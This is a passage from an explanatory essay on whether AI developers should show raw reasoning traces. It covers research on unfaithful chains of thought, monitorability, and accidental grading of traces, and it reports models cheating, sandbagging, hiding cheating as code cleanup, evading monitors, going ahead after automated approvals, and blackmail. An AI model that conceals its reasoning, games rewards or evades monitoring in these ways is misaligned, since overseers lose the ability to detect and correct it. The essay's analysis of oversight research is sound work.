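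Users could also find this out without the trace. eWeek reported that one user asked Grok to print all the instructions it followed for such a question, and the list included the order to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. VentureBeat credited screenshots by a user known as "Wyatt Walls" with revealing the prompt. xAI presented its system prompts as open to users, but The Decoder (2025) disputed this because the prompt contained an order never to display it.

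The trace still had an advantage because it showed the instruction to users who had asked about something else, whereas a user has to suspect hidden instructions before asking for a list of them. But the trace alone could not confirm the instruction, because a model can misdescribe its own instructions. The public could be sure of this one because other users obtained the wording and xAI admitted the change.

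Researchers have learned more from open traces than users have, because they can collect thousands of them and edit them. Lim and colleagues cite *Thought anchors* (Bogdan, Macar, Nanda and Conmy, 2025), which found that a few steps, such as those that set up a plan or change the approach, disproportionately influence the final answer. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) looks for habits of reasoning that are more common in traces that reach the right answer. To test whether these habits matter, the researchers summarize a model's own reasoning, add the helpful habits, remove the harmful ones, and expand the result into a full trace. Summaries written by the developer would not work well for either project, because the researchers couldn't tell whether a missing step was absent from the reasoning or only from the summary.

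Open traces also let researchers check summaries against the original reasoning. *R3* (2025), a project that trains models to grade other models' answers, used R1's reasoning after a model had shortened it. Five people compared a sample of the shortened traces with the originals and rated their faithfulness at 2.8 out of 3 on average. That is a good result, but the model was told to keep the same tone and order of thought, and a company writing summaries for a chat window may want something quite different. Outsiders normally can't make this comparison for hosted models because they don't have the original traces. Asimov's Addendum criticized this in 2025 and argued that businesses using models in critical applications should get full traces and that safety researchers should get enough data to test their methods.

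### Which of these gains does a summary keep?

Users who want to know whether to believe an answer lose little by reading a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw trace. Palod and colleagues found that, on problems participants said they could not solve, people judged 59% of answers correctly with the raw trace, 57% with a summary, and 47% with the answer alone. A summary can also preserve some of the model's reconsideration. ChatGPT's summary of o1's work on a crossword included a passage in which the model noticed that two entries clashed and considered another word.

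But a raw trace may contain warning signs that a summary obscures. Participants in the same study called R1's raw trace unhelpful in 43.5% of cases. They accepted only 36% of the answers in those cases and judged 67% of them correctly, a higher share than when they found the trace helpful. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a useful sign of a flawed solution. The effect was weaker for summaries. Participants decided for themselves which traces were unhelpful, and the groups were small, so the finding is tentative and worth testing in another study.

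Builders need the raw text more often. A summary may show that a model chose the wrong approach, but it's less likely to include a misread date, because the model that writes the summary has no information about which detail the builder is looking for. A summary can also be wrong. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared Claude's official summaries with the reasoning behind them and found one that presented checking an answer as deriving it independently.

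The case for raw traces is strongest when the reader has reason to doubt the developer. A summary could have mentioned Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump, but xAI would have controlled the model that wrote it and could have told it to leave out system prompts. A customer disputing a bill and a researcher checking whether a company's summaries are accurate are in the same position. These readers need text that the developer has not edited, and they can no longer get it from an ordinary account for the leading hosted models. They can study open models instead, but they may then learn little about the model that most people use, as Fernandes and colleagues found when they had to replace GPT-5 with gpt-oss-20b.

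## Does the displayed reasoning tell the reader what the model is doing?

A model can act on things it never writes down, so its raw reasoning can leave out part of what led to an answer even when the developer shows every token. People who read the reasoning to check an answer usually assume it is complete. Anthropic warned about such omissions when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Later that year it published an experiment on how often models left out something that had changed their answers.

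### What did the hint experiment find?

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models multiple-choice questions in two versions, one plain and one with a hint that pointed to a particular option. Some hints were innocent, such as a user's remark that the answer was probably C. Others were hints a well-behaved model ought to mention, such as a note giving an answer obtained through unauthorized access to a system.

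Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but answers C when the prompt hints at C. The hint probably caused the switch, so a complete account of the reasoning would mention it. The researchers checked whether the traces for such switches acknowledged using the hint, correcting for switches that would have happened by chance. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the hinted answer but no sign that the hint had influenced it. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not just being brief.

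These figures cover only the questions where a planted hint changed the answer, so they don't mean that three-quarters of Claude's traces are misleading. Nobody knows how often something similar happens in ordinary use. The hints were also very easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is C" can choose C without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the hint.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, changed the hints so that a model had to do a calculation before it could use them. The traces then almost always showed the model working through the hint, as one would expect if the trace serves as working memory. METR concluded that a monitor can learn a great deal about complicated behaviour from traces, even if they don't reliably reveal simple influences.

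METR's result is more reassuring for a safety team than for an ordinary user. A safety team worries most about a model planning something complex, which would probably require written steps. A user is more likely to encounter simple influences on the model's answer. If he mentions which of two investments he prefers, the model can agree with him in one step and then write a page of sensible reasons. He could read the whole trace and still not learn that his preference had determined the answer.

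### How does OpenAI measure what a trace reveals?

Researchers can seldom test faithfulness outside experiments like Anthropic's, because they rarely know what caused an answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, argue that faithfulness is also too strict a standard. If a model doing long multiplication never writes down that 2 × 2 = 4, its trace is incomplete, but any reader who knows that fact can still follow it. They prefer to measure monitorability, which depends on the reader as well as the text. A reader may be unable to tell what the model is doing because the trace leaves out the information or presents it in a form the reader can't understand.

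In December 2025, OpenAI tested monitorability by asking a monitor questions about what a model had done. Some tests resembled the hint experiment. The monitor had to notice that a change to the prompt had influenced the answer. In other tests, it had to identify which of a few possible methods a model had used on a mathematics problem, or whether the model had cheated on a coding task.

According to the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI scored each monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work.

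Monitors that could read the trace outperformed those that could not in almost every test, and they did better when the model had reasoned for longer. OpenAI found that it could sometimes replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model was nearly as capable and easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Any developer that wants informative traces, for itself or for its users, may need this extra computing power.

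OpenAI also tried asking models about their behaviour after they had answered, with questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The new trace the model wrote before replying gave the monitor more information than the reply alone. OpenAI concluded that models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user", though it called these results preliminary. The results are a bad sign for Anthropic's "middle way" of letting users question a model about its reasoning instead of reading it. Honesty training might help, but users would be relying on the model's replies, which are less informative than its traces.

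### How far has monitorability fallen?

In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Six months later, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was substantially less monitorable than earlier models. OpenAI compared Astra mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, using both ordinary tests and adversarial ones in which it pushed the model to evade the monitor.

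| Test | Monitor reads only the trace | Monitor reads only the actions and answers | Monitor reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Worse for Astra than for Sol at most trace lengths | Better for Astra than for Sol | Worse for Astra at most lengths |
| Adversarial (sabotage that the model is told to hide) | Astra evaded it much more often than Sol did | Caught far more than the trace-only monitor | Astra almost never evaded the most sensitive monitor |

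In the ordinary tests, most of the fall came from Astra writing shorter traces. More of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared long traces from the two models, much of the difference disappeared. It remained in a few tests, including a set of health questions where OpenAI had changed the prompt in a way that shifted the model's answers. In its traces, Astra gave reasons that appeared unrelated to the change, much as Claude and R1 had done with hints. Yet Astra acknowledged the influence in its final answers to these questions more often than Sol did.

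On coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described the same kind of workaround as routine code cleanup. OpenAI did not take this as proof that Astra was hiding anything on purpose, but a customer reading the trace could still miss the cheating.

The adversarial results are harder to apply to everyday use because OpenAI told Astra to misbehave and avoid detection. Under those instructions, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitor detecting it, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. When a task required Astra to write out its reasoning, the steps were visible, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide them inside innocent-looking text.

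OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter statement published with the model, stressed that the company's findings came largely from adversarial tests. That is a fair description of the evidence on evasion, but monitorability also fell in the ordinary tests, where nobody had told Astra to hide anything. Those tests are closer to what a paying customer would see.

The fall is unlikely to be a statistical artifact like the one Guan and colleagues found in OpenAI's earlier work. In that case, monitorability on a test of deliberate underperformance seemed to drop late in a training run because the model had nearly stopped underperforming, and the monitor was marked down for failing to detect something that wasn't happening. Guan and colleagues devised a filter to remove such cases, and OpenAI used it when testing Astra.

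OpenAI released Astra anyway, because other tests suggested that it was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. Some of that evidence depends on the traces. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, and OpenAI says it identified misbehaviour by judging the trace. A model that writes down less could be flagged less often without behaving any better. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection to several of OpenAI's alignment results. The objection doesn't apply to tests of what the model did. In one such test, Sol attacked an off-limits target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

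The next model seems to have continued the trend, at least in adversarial tests. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitors "in some tests", according to the blogger Zvi, who quoted its system card. The newer model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. Zvi concluded that reading traces has, or soon will have, little value where it matters, but accepted that monitors could still catch particular sabotage attempts if they had access to both the trace and the actions. The quoted finding is about evasion, so by itself it isn't evidence that the trend continued in ordinary use.

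### Why do newer models reveal less?

Astra can write shorter traces partly because it can do more without them. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, Astra managed a much wider range of tasks than earlier models had. These included questions that required an immediate number, so it could not have done the working in its answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured how long a person would need to solve the mathematics problems that Astra could solve without written reasoning. Its results suggest that this time may have grown about tenfold, to roughly 30 minutes. AISI warned that the estimate might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training.

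In the week of Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the model's performance but would also make it reveal less of its "thinking". The technique, recurrent depth, sends information through some of the model's layers more than once before the model produces the next token. Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı*, a Turkish news article, describes it as several rounds of processing that the model does not fully write out.

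The main reason to expect traces to be informative is that a model has to write down intermediate results. Recurrent depth weakens this reason because it lets the model pass results back to earlier layers internally, so it can do a longer calculation before it has to write anything. A little recurrence would lengthen that calculation only somewhat, but a model with a great deal of it might need hardly any written reasoning.

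OpenAI disputed the report. It accepted that Astra wrote out its reasoning less often but said this was unintentional, according to Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI and first author of the 2025 position paper on monitoring traces, attributed the change to a jump in the model's intelligence. He ruled out architectural changes and direct training pressure on the trace.

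*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth and that greater capability explains much of the decline in monitorability. It doubts that capability explains all of it, because the decline was larger than earlier models had suggested it would be. It also notes that in OpenAI's research from March, reinforcement learning had made models less able to control what they wrote in their traces, whereas Astra's ability to do this grew during training. OpenAI confirmed the growth in its system card and said it was still investigating the cause.

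Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave a fuller account. It examined two things that should make monitoring harder: what a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control its trace. Models could do more without written reasoning if their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and after some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace.

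The study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. In some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning traces were no better at evading monitors, so OpenAI treats both measures as imperfect substitutes for measuring how well a model can be monitored.

The November study supports Korbak's view that more capable models need to write less. But it also lists architecture as a cause, which Korbak had ruled out for Astra. Both could be right if the architectural changes that matter in the study had little effect in Astra. The cause affects what developers can do about the problem. They could choose not to use recurrent depth, but they are unlikely to give up better pretraining, since that is much of what makes a new model worth releasing.

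OpenAI's researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. Pachocki had already written in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring was "progressively diminishing", a line quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. This would make raw traces least informative in the strong models that Anthropic had in mind when it said it would reconsider showing traces.

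### What does a summary leave out?

Most people who use hosted models see at most a summary of the reasoning. The model may leave information out of its reasoning, and the summarizer may drop some of what remains. The summarizer can only guess at anything the model didn't write. As a made-up example, if a model mentions an influence on its answer in 40% of its traces and the summarizer keeps 75% of those mentions, the reader learns of the influence in 30% of cases.

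A summary may also make a poor trace look better than it is. If the model describes cheating as tidying up, the summarizer will probably repeat that description, and the reader won't see the surrounding details that might have raised suspicion. The reader can't tell from the length of a summary whether the model wrote almost nothing.

There is very little evidence on how much summarising a model's reasoning hinders readers from detecting misbehaviour. The misleading Claude summary in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* is a single example, so it gives no error rate, and the shortened R1 traces in *R3* were not summaries written for customers. No published study appears to measure how often a leading hosted model's summaries leave out what a reader would need to detect misbehaviour.

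OpenAI could run such a study without much difficulty. It already compares monitors that read the trace, the actions or both, and it could add one that reads only the summary shown to customers. If that monitor did almost as well as one with the raw trace, users would lose little by getting summaries. If it did no better than one with only the actions and answers, the summary would be useless for this purpose. The result might differ between models, because a summarizer has more to leave out when the original is long.

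### Is a less informative trace still worth showing?

An incomplete trace can still be good evidence of a problem when it mentions one. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it would invent references, a reader had good reason to distrust the bibliography. Readers can conclude much less from a trace that contains nothing suspicious.

If a model often leaves out a hint that decided its answer, readers learn little from a trace that doesn't mention the hint. Suppose a hint in the prompt decides one answer in ten, and the model mentions it in 25% of those cases and never otherwise. Out of 1,000 answers, the hint decides 100, and the model doesn't mention it in 75 of those traces. It doesn't mention the hint in the other 900 traces either. When a trace doesn't mention the hint, the chance that the hint decided the answer is therefore 75/975, or about 7.7%, only slightly below the 10% chance before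 reading the trace. If the model mentioned the hint in 90% of the cases where it decided the answer, that chance would fall to 10/910, or about 1.1%.

Less informative traces mainly hurt readers who want reassurance. A programmer looking for the cause of a known mistake needs only one useful line, and many traces will still contain one, though fewer will as traces get shorter. A user deciding whether to believe an answer mostly relies on seeing nothing wrong. That user may also be misled, since the summaries that Fernandes and colleagues tested raised trust but not accuracy. If traces become less informative and people trust them as much as before, showing them could do some users more harm than good.

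A developer that shows reasoning could reduce this risk by telling readers how much the reasoning usually leaves out. Guan and colleagues promised that OpenAI would report monitorability results for future reasoning models for as long as monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. Users can't judge from an average score whether one particular answer is sound, but seeing the score could discourage them from treating reasoning with no visible problems as proof that it is.

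A complete record of an agent's actions may now be more useful to customers than it used to be. Monitors that read only Astra's actions and answers did better than they had with Sol, although OpenAI attributes part of the improvement to flaws in the tests. Developers could give customers this record without publishing any reasoning.

A record of a model's actions doesn't show what the model understood when it took them. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra often asked the user for permission to go further, and sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies. In some of these cases, the raw trace showed that Astra had recognized the replies as automated. Someone reading only the record of actions might have taken this for an honest misunderstanding.

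## Could showing the reasoning teach a model to hide it?

In February 2025, Anthropic speculated that a model might learn to hide some of its thoughts if they were displayed. This could happen only if displaying them affected how the developer trains its models or what a model knows while it works.

There are four ways that showing a model's reasoning could teach a model to hide it. The developer might respond to readers' complaints by rewarding pleasant-looking traces. Training on the answers might change the traces as a side effect. Later models might be trained on published traces and people's comments on them. Or a model might write more carefully when it has information that someone is reading.

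### Rewarding traces that read well

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the developer rewards only correct answers, the model gains nothing from making its reasoning trace look innocent. But if the developer also rewards traces for how they read, a model that used to write out its plans to cheat can earn the extra reward in two ways. It can stop cheating, or it can cheat without writing the plan down, and a grader reading the trace can't tell which it did.

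In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model cheated on coding tasks and often wrote in its trace that it was cheating, where a monitor could catch it. They then added the monitor's verdict to the reward, so that the model lost points when its trace showed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its trace gave much less sign of it.

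The public never saw those traces, so the experiment tested the effect of reward, not of publication. It is still relevant because a developer that publishes traces may be tempted to impose a similar penalty. Korbak and colleagues describe direct pressure, in which a company trains the trace to be shorter, follow a certain style or avoid offensive content.

They also describe a less obvious pressure, which starts with the people who rate a model's answers. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one comes with a trace that describes the question as silly. A rater who reads both traces may prefer the other answer. The developer trains a reward model to imitate the raters' choices, then uses it to score new answers. Those scores can reflect what the raters thought of the traces, even though the reward model's input never includes a trace.

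Reports from users could have a similar effect. Suppose a user reports a trace in which the model plans to invent references, and the developer changes the training until such plans no longer appear. The new model may have stopped inventing references, or it may still invent them without mentioning the plan in its trace. Korbak and colleagues raise this problem for developers who use traces to find and fix flawed training tasks. Over several training runs, the developer may inadvertently select models whose traces look harmless.

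Anthropic described a precaution against this in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. When monitoring finds a problem, the company builds a simple test that recreates it, then writes training data that differs from both the test and the original case. It doesn't train directly on the monitors' verdicts, so it can still use the monitors to check whether the fix worked. A company could treat users' reports the same way.

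There is some evidence of past pressure to clean up traces. In the same report, Anthropic wrote that some of its earlier models had "some incentives to minimize harmful content" in their reasoning. It did not name those models or explain the incentives, so this doesn't show that public display was the cause. A developer may also have a good reason to shape traces. Korbak and colleagues think doing so might make models reason more safely, and accept that a dramatic improvement in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability.

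### What happened when graders saw traces by accident?

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to avoid rewarding models for how their reasoning traces read, but both have done it by mistake. These accidents are useful evidence because they involved commercial models and much weaker pressure than Baker and colleagues applied.

During Claude Mythos Preview's training, a technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the model's reasoning traces in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (individual attempts at a training task). These episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and some science and engineering problems. The code sometimes included models that predict what people would prefer, so a trace could have gained or lost reward based on its predicted appeal. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but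 thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long traces, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time. The error may have caused this increase, but it also affected Claude Opus 4.6, which did not show the same improvement. Another difference, such as Mythos Preview's greater general ability, may be a better explanation.

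Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, described two earlier cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood thought Anthropic's process was too weak for a company that expects rapid progress in AI, but praised the company for reporting the problem and congratulated OpenAI on apparently avoiding the same mistake.

OpenAI then disclosed in May 2026 that it had made the mistake too. It had built a system to detect whether graders, the language models that read and score training attempts, could see traces. It ran the system on past training and found that some could. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its findings and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

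| Model | What graders could see | Cause | What users could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Some traces | Unclear priorities about training on traces | At first, most traces in full |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Traces in under 0.01% of samples, near the end of training | Technical error | Summary |
| Claude Mythos Preview (also Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) | Traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes | A different technical error | Summary; for Mythos Preview, an empty field by default |
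| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Traces, through a grader that scored 1.5% of attempts | Accidental access | Summary |

OpenAI found no sign of substantial harm. Seeing the trace had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no difference in its monitorability score. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, various amounts of training pressure were too weak to change the trace properties that OpenAI measured. All but one of those experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had.

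Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident had caused. It still worried about things a model would rarely write. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader had marked down only those. The grader scored 1.5% of all attempts, so it would have marked down 15 in every million. OpenAI's comparison of graders could easily miss such a small effect. Its monitorability score might not change either, because the model could still write openly about everything else. But a large training run has so many attempts that the model might learn never to mention the wish.

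Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed evidence of this kind. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. OpenAI also treats the total amount of training as a commercial secret, so readers who don't already trust the company can't rule it out.

Baker and colleagues' experiment and these accidents suggest that the amount and target of the pressure matter. Deliberately penalising a model for admitting to cheating can remove most of those admissions. Brief exposure to graders that were not told to penalise admissions has had no measured effect on common behaviour, and its effect on rare admissions is unknown. Nobody has established how much pressure between these two levels is safe.

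The accidents also show that graders can still see traces that are hidden from users. Opus 4 is the only model in the table whose raw traces users could generally read, and Redwood attributed that case to unclear priorities rather than user complaints.

### When training on answers changes the trace

A model writes its trace and its answer with largely the same weights, so a developer that trains the answers to be agreeable can also make the traces more agreeable, even if no grader sees a trace. Researchers call this spillover.

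Mythos Preview occasionally writes text that resembles reasoning in its messages to users. Anthropic thinks that training could make this text more user-friendly, and that the model might then carry those habits into its actual trace and write down fewer secrets. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that this kind of spillover is important. He guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't distinguish strongly between the trace and the answer. He doubts that the accidental grading was the main cause. In its review of OpenAI's accident, Redwood Research also thought it "very plausible" that spillover had mattered more than the small amount of accidental grading.

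These are informed guesses, and neither company has published a measurement that separates spillover from other causes. If Greenblatt is right, though, hiding the trace would do little to prevent spillover, because users and graders would still see the answers and the developer would still train the model to make them helpful and polite. Publishing the trace would add to spillover only if it made the model treat the trace more like a message to the user. A developer could try to prevent that by training the model to keep the two kinds of writing separate.

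### Published traces as training data

Developers train new models on text from the internet, which may include published reasoning traces, papers about monitoring, system cards, and posts in which people laugh at a model's reasoning or report it for misbehaviour. A later model might learn from such text that people read traces, and which statements attract attention.

The closest evidence concerns a different behaviour, blackmail. Anthropic believes that when Claude models acting as agents resorted to it, the root cause was something they had learned during their initial training on text, which later training had not suppressed enough. That makes it credible that a model could learn bad conduct from its training text, but it isn't evidence that published traces have taught any model to conceal its reasoning.

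Training on thousands of candid published traces might even teach a model to write candidly itself. Commentary about traces is more likely to teach a model to hide its reasoning, because it describes them from the reader's point of view, but hiding the traces would not eliminate that commentary. OpenAI withholds Astra's raw traces from customers, but it published excerpts in the GPT-6 Astra system card and described in detail how its monitors performed.

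Developers also privately train new models on traces from older ones. Anthropic starts training new Claude models on reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models, and this chain goes back to the models that had some incentive to write less harmful content. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI also sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones. A new model could learn its predecessor's habit of leaving things out, even if the public had never seen either model's traces. This training seems a more direct way to pass on such habits than scattered traces on the internet, because the developer is deliberately training the model to imitate the text.

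A developer that publishes traces can try to keep them out of later training. Anthropic already tries to exclude public collections of alignment tests by looking for canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that mark a file for exclusion. A trace that a user had copied into a forum post would be harder to exclude, because the user might not have copied the marker with it.

### Does a model write differently when it knows it has readers?

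A model could change its trace without any new training if it knew that someone was reading and could control what it wrote. Researchers call the ability to control the trace controllability. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, describes a test of it. The researchers took more than 13,000 tasks from existing collections and added an instruction about the trace to each, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. A model's score is the share of its traces that follow the instruction.

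The researchers tested 13 reasoning models, and OpenAI reported that no "current frontier model" among them scored above 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the top score in the accompanying study, at 36.1%. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI excluded this model because it was already a year old.

Displaying a model's traces doesn't guarantee high controllability. Anthropic had published Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw traces, and its high score is consistent with the worry about display. But DeepSeek's R1 traces were just as public, and R1 had the lowest score, 0.1%. Two models that differed in many other ways can't settle whether display raises controllability.

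The models followed instructions about their final answers between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time, so their failures were not due to misunderstanding. According to The Decoder, one model that was told not to use the word "XOR" noticed that it had, wrote "Oops", and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring at the time, though it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

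These scores have since risen. Six months later, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on question-answering tasks from the same collection. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra solved a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters throughout its trace. Longer traces are harder to control, so models need to be compared on traces of similar length, and the 60.9% can't be compared directly with the scores from March. The UK's AI Security Institute also found a large increase, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra.

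OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's traces by grading them, and it had not published the raw traces of its earlier hosted models. So the jump probably wasn't caused by a penalty like the one in Baker and colleagues' experiment or by a policy of showing users everything. Astra's controllability rose along with its ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning, and that ability also made it harder to monitor. A model that doesn't need its trace to reach the answer can use the trace to follow an instruction.

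Writing in alternating capitals is very different from hiding a plan, and OpenAI acknowledged that the test was only a practical substitute. The ideal test would check whether a model with bad aims of its own could keep them out of its trace. OpenAI came somewhat closer with Astra by telling the model about a monitor and watching what it did.

In one of these tests, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy computer system, because the model rarely did so unprompted. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that could read only the trace caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading the trace, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks had no written reasoning at all. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

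In another test, OpenAI told Astra to answer some questions about dangerous subjects wrongly on purpose. This time, mentioning the monitor to Astra made little difference to how often the monitor detected the deliberate mistakes. Detection dropped only when OpenAI explicitly told Astra to avoid being caught. The monitor then caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's under the same instruction. So Astra can conceal some things when told to, and it may write less merely because it knows about a monitor, but that knowledge doesn't always have this effect.

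OpenAI did not test what happens when a model believes that ordinary users can read its trace. The message in the decoy test described a monitor, and Astra was carrying out an attack that a monitor would likely flag. A model helping someone with a spreadsheet has much less to conceal, and it might respond differently when the reader is a customer rather than a security system.

A model would still be observed if developers hid its traces from users. OpenAI runs its misbehaviour monitor on all of Astra's work with tools, including work for customers, and lets the monitor read the trace. A model that holds back reasoning because it is being read would therefore have a reason to do so whether or not users could see the trace. Developers could leave the monitor out of the model's instructions, but the model might still learn about monitoring from its training text.

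### Does hiding a trace protect it?

None of these experiments changed whether the public could read a model's traces. Baker and colleagues changed the reward, and the accidents changed what graders could see. In the controllability test, models received instructions about their writing, and in the decoy test, Astra was told about a monitor. To test publication, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, publish the traces of only one, and follow what happened to that model and its successors.

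Without such a test, the case for hiding traces depends mainly on how one expects companies to behave. Complaints about raw traces could push a company to train the next model's traces to look safe, a danger that OpenAI cited for o1 and that Korbak and colleagues took seriously. If users never see the traces, they can't complain about them, and the company can avoid that training.

A developer can publish traces without training on readers' reactions to them. A complaint affects a model only if the developer turns it into a reward or a training example. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, Anthropic warned users about the trace's colder tone instead of training it away. It also encrypted seriously harmful passages but let the model keep writing them, since they might still help it reach a harmless answer.

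This example shows that a company can make this choice, but not that it would keep making it. Anthropic showed nearly complete raw traces for only a short time, and it had called the feature provisional. A company with many more users, or one recently embarrassed by a news story, might find it harder to avoid shaping the traces. It could also shape them before anyone complained, to suit what it expected users to like.

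Hiding traces also has a weakness, because outsiders can't check whether the company has kept its commitments. If raw traces were public, researchers could compare one model with the next and might notice that the traces had become suspiciously tidy. When traces are private, the public has to rely on the company to find and report its own mistakes. To their credit, Anthropic and OpenAI did report theirs, but each discovered its mistake only after releasing at least one affected model.

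Summaries avoid much of the conflict because a company can make them polite enough to satisfy most readers without training the model that did the reasoning. The argument against showing the raw text is weaker for researchers and programmers who ask for it, since they know what they are getting and are less likely to demand that it sound nicer.

A developer that publishes raw traces could support its promise with checks on its training. Redwood Research suggests an automated test for accidental grading, which alters a trace, leaves everything else in the attempt unchanged, and checks whether the reward changes. It also suggests that staff inspect random samples of what the graders receive. If 8% of samples contain a trace, the chance that 100 random samples all miss the problem is about 0.02%. If only 0.01% contain one, 100 samples have about a 1% chance of finding it, so the automated test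 is essential for rare errors. Redwood estimates that one person could have set up a fairly reliable process at Anthropic in a couple of weeks.

These checks would work equally well for public and private traces, but they detect only graders that see the text directly. They would miss human raters who had read the traces and let them influence their choices. A developer that wanted to publish traces and keep them useful for monitoring would also have to keep the reasoning from the people who rate its models' answers.

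## Does visible reasoning make a model easier to copy?

Even if a developer kept readers' reactions out of its training, rivals could still train their own models on any raw traces it published. OpenAI cited competitive advantage when it hid o1's reasoning in 2024, and it now also argues that copying is dangerous. Whether the concern is competition or safety, the harm from publishing depends on how much more a rival can learn from a raw trace than from the answers and summaries that customers already get.

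### How does one model learn from another's reasoning?

To distil one model (the teacher) into another (the student), a developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. The developer throws out bad replies, for example solutions that end in a wrong answer, and uses the rest for supervised fine-tuning. The student takes a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's reply, and estimates how likely each possible next token is. The training program then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual next token more likely.

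The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigned to the teacher's token. A token assigned 90% adds about 0.1 to the error, while one assigned 1% adds about 4.6. The student therefore changes most in response to steps it would not have written itself. Many developers then train the student further with reinforcement learning on new problems.

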